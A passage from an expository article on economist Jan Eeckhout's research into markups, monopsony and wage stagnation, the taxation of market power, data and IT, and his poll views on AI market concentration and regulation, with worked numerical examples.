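The markdown is the revenue an extra worker adds divided by that worker's wage. In a May 2022 draft, Deb and colleagues estimate that between 1997 and 2016 the average markup rose from 1.45 to 1.93, while the average markdown rose only from 1.33 to 1.38. For a firm with these average values and revenue of 100 per worker, the wage would have fallen from about 52 to 38. If only the markdown had changed, the wage would have fallen to 50.

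The estimates come from US Census Bureau records of individual workplaces. These records do not show which firms compete, so Deb and colleagues assign workplaces in the same industry to markets at random. They then choose the number of competitors that best reproduces the observed patterns of employment and of revenue relative to payroll. That number fell over the period. To separate the effects of the two kinds of market power, they calculate what wages would be if firms lacked one or both.

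Their estimates of how much each kind of power contributes to the wage loss have varied between versions. The draft attributes 77% of the 2016 wage loss to monopoly and 49% to monopsony, compared with an economy that has neither. The shares add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap. Suppose wages would be 100 without market power, 60 with monopoly alone, 70 with monopsony alone and 42 with both. The total loss is 58. Monopoly alone would cause a loss of 40, or 69% of the total, and monopsony alone a loss of 30, or 52%.

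The published article instead divides wage stagnation into shares that add up to 100%: 75% from monopoly and 25% from monopsony in 2016. An abstract for a lecture series listed by the BBVA Foundation puts monopoly's share at 60%. In his 2026 slides, Eeckhout repeats the draft's markups and markdowns but attributes 69% of the effect on the wage level and 80% of the stagnation to monopoly. Monopoly is the larger cause in every version.

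The result also depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the same firms compete for customers and for workers, so a single number of competitors determines their power over both. It also includes labor as the only input, so a gap between revenue and pay caused by spending on capital or materials could look like market power.

Eeckhout presented related research in the Walras–Bowley Lecture at the Econometric Society's North American meeting in June 2021. The work became an article in *Econometrica* (Deb, Eeckhout and colleagues, 2024) on how market power affects differences in pay. One such difference is the skill premium, how much more workers with a college education earn on average than workers with at most a high school education. This premium has grown from 50% to nearly 100% since the 1980s.

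In the working-paper version, *Market Power and Wage Inequality*, Deb and colleagues use a model to estimate that a less competitive market structure accounted for only 7% of the rise in the wage premium for a degree between 1997 and 2016, but half of the increase in wage variance between workplaces.

### The cost of market power and what taxes can do about it

Market power also affects total output. In *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2021) fit a model to US data on markups, costs and the movement of workers between firms. They find that changes in both technology and market structure are needed to explain the data. Production shifted to better firms, which raised welfare, but high prices and greater overhead reduced it by more, and the net effect was to make welfare 9% lower in 2016 than in 1980. In slides from 2026,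 Eeckhout puts the loss of output and welfare at 8% of GDP, citing a 2022 version of this research along with other work. The model is fitted to the disputed rise in markups, so a smaller rise would probably imply a smaller loss.

In *The Profit Paradox* (2021), written for general readers, Eeckhout argues that technological progress should benefit workers by lowering prices and raising the demand for labor, but that dominant firms keep much of the gain. Profits and share prices can therefore do well while most people's wages stagnate. The book won Princeton University's William G. Bowen Award for books on labor and public policy.

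In his slides, Eeckhout names weak antitrust enforcement since the early 1980s, technological change and globalization as causes of the rise in market power. Nathan Miller, who also co-wrote the comment on the markup estimates, disputes the role of enforcement in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (2024), a review of the research. He finds that long-run studies of particular industries show a large role for technology and do not identify weak enforcement as a source of greater market power. If he is right, stricter enforcement may do less for wages than Eeckhout expects. Baker and Scott Morton have challenged Miller's reading in ProMarket, arguing that several kinds of evidence, each with different weaknesses, show market power growing.

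A government could also leave firms' market power alone and tax the proceeds. Eeckhout, Chunyang Fu, Wenjian Li and Xi Weng analyzed this option in *Optimal Taxation and Market Power*, published in the *American Economic Review* in January 2026. In the 2021 version, they examined how a government should tax workers' wages and entrepreneurs' profits when firms have market power. They found that well-designed taxes can raise welfare substantially but are severely limited as a way to correct the harm from market power itself.

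For example, suppose a firm's marginal cost is 10 and the number of units it sells is 22 minus its price. Its profit is highest at a price of 16, where it sells 6 units and earns 36. A 50% tax on profit gives the government 18 to distribute, but the firm will not change its price, because at 15 it would sell 7 units and earn 35, leaving 17.50 after tax instead of 18. Customers still go without 6 more units that they value above the cost of making them, a loss of 18. Competition would recover that loss by lowering the price, which the tax does not do.

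## Technology, AI and recent honors, 2022 to 2026

Markup estimates measure the gap between prices and costs but don't explain why it has grown. Since 2022 Eeckhout has paid more attention to the role of technology. In *Monopolis i competència a l'era digital*, a lecture for the Irla Foundation in Catalonia, Eeckhout (2023) attributed about 20% of the rise in market power to more permissive competition policy and almost 80% to technological change and globalization together. This attribution is closer to Miller's reading of the evidence than Eeckhout's calls for stricter regulation might suggest.

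His explanation is that digital products are expensive to build but cheap to supply to one more user. Suppose a program costs 1,000 to write and 1 to supply to each user. The cost per user is 11 with 100 users, but only 2 with 1,000. One firm serving everyone therefore has the lowest cost per user, but without rivals it can charge far more than it needs to cover its costs. Eeckhout notes that oil, energy and transport had similar economies of scale more than a century ago, but that the scale is larger now because digital markets are global.

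He adds that a free product does not prove that a market is competitive. Google Maps is free to users because advertisers pay for it. If advertisers pay too much, they recover the money by raising the prices of their own products.

### How data affects markups

Eeckhout and Laura Veldkamp, an economist at Columbia University, examined one such technology in *Data and Market Power* (2022). In their model, firms use data to forecast demand. Better forecasts reduce risk, which encourages firms to produce more. Higher output gives them a stronger reason to invest in lowering their costs. These two effects move markups in opposite directions.

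For example, suppose a product's price is on average 22 minus the number of units sold, and its marginal cost is 10. A firm that can forecast demand perfectly makes 6 units and sells them at 16, a markup of 1.6. A firm that cannot forecast demand, and counts risk as a cost equal to half the square of its output, makes only 4 units and sells them at an average price of 18. Its markup of 1.8 includes compensation for risk, which it would no longer need if data let it forecast demand perfectly.

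Now suppose new equipment would lower the marginal cost from 10 to 8. It would add 13 to the profit of the firm with data, but only about 8.7 to the risk-adjusted profit of the other firm, which makes fewer units. If the equipment costs 10, only the firm with data buys it. That firm then makes 7 units and sells them at 15 each, so its markup rises to about 1.88. Its customers pay less than they would pay the firm without data, even though its markup is higher.

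The effect also depends on whether economists measure the markup of a product, a firm or an industry. Suppose a firm spends equal amounts on making two products with markups of 1.2 and 1.8, so that its sales are 1.5 times its costs. The firm learns from data that the second product is in demand and shifts production until that product accounts for three-quarters of its costs. Even if both product markups fall by 0.05, the firm's overall markup rises to 1.6. An industry's average markup can rise similarly, because firms with more data grow and count for more in the average.

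Company accounts usually combine all of a firm's products, so markups calculated from them can rise even if no product's markup has risen. Benkard and colleagues found that, outside finance, markups fell within firms while sales moved toward high-markup firms. This pattern is compatible with the industry effect, but many other causes could also produce it. The 2022 paper is theoretical and does not estimate how much of the rise in markups is due to data.

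The model applies to any firm that uses data, including firms outside the technology sector. In the 2023 lecture, Eeckhout cites Inditex, the clothing group that owns Zara. Inditex uses AI in logistics and production, and to learn what customers want. He links such technology to the company's dominant position. AI could therefore increase the market power of firms that use it as well as those that sell it.

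### Office work in expensive cities

Eeckhout studied cities again with Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro in *IT and Urban Polarization*, which circulated in 2021 and appeared in a journal in 2026. They ask why information technology (IT) has changed office work more in some cities than in others. Their explanation starts with housing costs, as *Spatial Sorting* did.

Software costs about the same everywhere, but employers have to pay workers more where housing is expensive. Suppose a routine office job pays 40,000 a year in a small city and 47,200 in a large one, and software that does the same work costs 45,000. Only the employer in the large city saves money by replacing the worker. If the software's price falls to 38,000, both employers save money, but the one in the large city saves more.

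Eeckhout and his coauthors find that firms in large, expensive cities invest most in IT. Routine cognitive jobs, such as clerical work and bookkeeping, have also declined most in these cities. In the 2021 version, they fit a model to the US economy between 1990 and 2015. In the model, the falling price of IT explains about half of the growth in the wage gap between routine and non-routine cognitive jobs, and 28% of the shift in employment from routine to non-routine cognitive jobs.

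These shares depend on the model. Firms in large cities might also adopt more technology because they employ more people who can use it well, which would produce a similar pattern even if housing costs played no role. The period studied also ends before the release of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Eeckhout commented on AI and wages in a poll of European economists by the University of Chicago's Clark Center. He thought it possible but uncertain that AI would reduce the earnings of many highly skilled workers over ten years. By automating routine cognitive tasks, it could lower the college premium, which he said might be desirable given what less educated workers earn. But he expected AI to create more "superstars" and to widen the gap between income from labor and income from capital and profits.

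Luis Garicano, an economist at the LSE, disagreed in the same poll about which skills are at risk. He said that AI, unlike earlier technology, makes non-routine cognitive skills redundant. If he is right, the workers who gained between 1990 and 2015 are now the most exposed, so that period is a poor guide to the effects of AI.

### Whether AI leads to monopoly

Eeckhout's known statements on AI are few and short, mostly poll comments of a sentence or two. The most relevant are in a poll on AI and market power. The poll probably dates from 2023, since the Clark Center's *European Economic Experts Panel* page lists it beside one on "recent bank failures".

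When the Clark Center asked whether AI would substantially increase problems of market power in digital markets, Eeckhout gave three reasons why competition would fail. The first is returns to scale, as in the software example. The second is network externalities, which arise when each new user makes a service more valuable to the others. The third is that data is "non-rival and excludable". One firm can use data without leaving less for others, so sharing it would be efficient, but its owner can keep others from using it.

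Another question in the poll was whether AI offers substantial opportunities for new firms in concentrated digital markets. Eeckhout replied that any entrants would probably replace the incumbents rather than compete with them, and become even more dominant.

Garicano was more optimistic. He argued that AI innovations are hard to protect as intellectual property and that adapting an existing model on cheap hardware seemed to work better than training a huge one from scratch. He thought barriers to entry were low because Meta offered open models, though he called the question unsettled. The two economists emphasize different inputs. Data may be easy to withhold even if the methods for using it are not, so market power depends partly on which of the two is scarcer.

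Olivier Blanchard, of the Peterson Institute, questioned why the largest firms should gain proportionally more from AI, which he described as a set of techniques that could benefit all firms. One possible answer comes from Eeckhout and Veldkamp's model, in which a firm with more data produces more and therefore gains more from each further reduction in cost. This argument would not hold if small firms could buy equally good forecasts from an AI company.

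In the Clark Center's *AI, Innovation and Society* poll, Eeckhout strongly agreed, with a confidence of 8 out of 10, that AI would create deep challenges for society that are hard to anticipate and contain. He left the technological challenges to computer scientists and AI specialists. He wrote that the biggest economic challenge was further concentration of monopoly power, and asked whether the five largest technology companies (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft) would become four, three, two "or even 1".

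In his 2023 lecture, Eeckhout described how this could happen. He had started using Microsoft's search engine, Bing, because it included ChatGPT, and he now considered it a serious competitor to Google. But he expected only one of them to win. If Google lost, Microsoft would dominate search as well as software, and the remaining giants would compete to avoid being the next to fall. He thought that without more regulation, only one company might be left.

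So far, the evidence on AI models favors Garicano. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) describes the frontier, measured by models' quality and price, as highly contested. Companies stay there for only a few months, and both established technology firms and specialized AI labs reach it and fall behind. Entrants have therefore challenged incumbents without securing the lasting dominance that Eeckhout predicted.

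But this does not settle the question of market power. The OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain, and a firm could lose its technical lead while keeping its customers. Nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China, and high fixed costs may eventually force some of today's competitors out.

The Clark Center's *Is AI Different?*, a summary of its polls and of discussions at an economics conference, reports that its US and European panels broadly expect the AI industry to be concentrated, with some room for newcomers. Conference participants were unsure whether chipmakers, model developers or the companies selling finished products would hold market power. If chipmakers held it, competition between model developers would not be enough to keep prices close to costs.

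### How to regulate dominant firms

In his 2023 and 2026 lectures, Eeckhout proposes policies for dominant digital firms in general, not specifically for AI companies. He explains mandatory interoperability most fully, which would require rival services to work together. A person can send an email from one provider to another, but not a message from WhatsApp to Telegram.

Suppose one messaging service has 900 users and a new one has 100. Most people will choose the larger service, even if the smaller one is better, because they can reach more people there. If the services are interoperable, users of either can reach all 1,000, so the smaller firm can compete on price and quality. Eeckhout prefers to set rules such as interoperability requirements in advance, instead of waiting to prosecute firms after they have harmed competition.

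Interoperability would probably do less for AI models. A chatbot can be useful even if nobody else uses it, so connecting it to a rival's users does not remove the rival's main advantage. If that advantage comes from data, requiring companies to share data would address it more directly, though it would raise privacy problems and reduce the incentive to collect data.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already promotes interoperability. Eeckhout welcomed the law in 2023 but said that the authorities had far too few resources to enforce it against companies with large teams of expert lawyers. In the Clark Center's *Responses To Market Power* poll, half of the economists on the panel agreed that inadequate resources substantially limit antitrust enforcement against dominant digital firms, and nobody disagreed. 12% agreed that the existing tools could in principle be effective, while 38%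 were uncertain.

In his January 2026 slides, Eeckhout also lists merger review, market investigations and utility-style regulation of dominant firms. He answers "maybe" to splitting up such firms. He argues that current policy focuses on direct harm to customers and workers and has few tools against the economy-wide effects of market power. For example, an authority that examines a single merger will find no harm to workers elsewhere, even if many such mergers together lower their pay.

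The case for utility regulation rests on the history of electricity, the telegraph and the railways. These industries produced dominant firms around 1900, and governments now regulate them as utilities. Utility regulation suits a market in which one supplier has the lowest costs and the product changes slowly. It would be hard to apply to AI models while the leading product changes every few months, because a regulator would have to keep revising the permitted price.

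Eeckhout doubts that good policies will be enough without political change. Market power produces profits, which pay for lobbying. Lobbying leads to favorable rules or weak enforcement, which increase market power. He calls this a vicious circle that is very hard to break. It is also a problem for his own proposals, since firms can lobby a utility regulator.

Eeckhout answered a Clark Center poll about the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024. He thought technology companies might adopt the EU's rules worldwide, just as some follow California's rules outside California. This would reduce any disadvantage to European firms. He also thought delayed or haphazard regulation would be worse for the industry than the Act, because uncertainty about future policy discourages investment.

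Garicano expected the Act's compliance costs to reduce research and innovation in the areas it treats as risky, and thought the Act would probably make European firms less competitive. Eeckhout's point about worldwide adoption does not fully answer this objection, because even if every company follows the same costly rules and none has an advantage, all of them may innovate less.

In another poll, the Clark Center asked whether US antitrust investigations of the dominant AI firms were warranted. Eeckhout strongly agreed, with a confidence of 9 out of 10. Of the 39 economists who answered, 30 agreed or strongly agreed, and one disagreed. The panel was divided over whether slowing the use of AI would be a better way to assess its harms than releasing it and studying the results. Ten agreed, 11 disagreed and 18 were uncertain. Eeckhout disagreed, with a confidence of 8.

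He did not explain that vote, the closest he comes in these polls to a position on AI safety. Another panelist, Silvana Tenreyro, supported slowing AI and cited the economist Chad Jones on existential risk. Eeckhout's answers favor restraining dominant firms rather than the technology, which is consistent with his work on market power. He also agreed that an effective national ban on chatbots would harm innovation. In January 2024 he spoke on a panel about inflation, inequality and "AI acceleration" at an antitrust conference in Brussels, according to The Capitol Forum's *Market Power Dysfunctions* (2024).

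### Honors and the next project

Eeckhout is a fellow of the Econometric Society, an international association of economists. In 2024 he chaired a panel that awards the ERC's Consolidator Grants, which support mid-career researchers. He has also been a board member of the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, the *Journal of Economic Theory* and the *Review of Economic Dynamics*. According to his ICREA biography, he has supervised more than 50 doctoral students.

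The jury for the 2025 Jaume I Award chose Eeckhout by acclamation. He received the 100,000-euro prize in Valencia on November 25 at a ceremony where King Felipe VI presided. According to UPF, he said the award recognized the problem of monopolies' effects on the economy and called his own research "a small grain of rice" within the work of many people. The jury described his main finding as a worldwide rise in firm concentration since 1980, but his best-known estimates are of markups, which can rise without an industry becoming more concentrated.

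An ERC Advanced Grant funded his research from 2020 to 2025 on the connection between market power and long-term economic trends. In June 2025 he won another, worth 2,455,000 euros, for a project from 2026 to 2031 on how market power affects the division of gains between companies, customers and workers.

The new project has three parts, according to UPF's announcement. In one, Eeckhout will use Belgian records of sales between firms, linked to employee records, to study how monopsony varies with firm size. These records could help separate low pay from high spending on materials, which was difficult in his earlier work on US wages. In another, he will use bank data on payrolls, accounts and company loans to study whether difficulty borrowing holds back firms with little market power and so strengthens their dominant rivals.

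In the remaining part, Eeckhout plans to use US census data to measure how labor-saving technology changes market power and the labor share. The announcement does not mention AI, but the question would apply to it.
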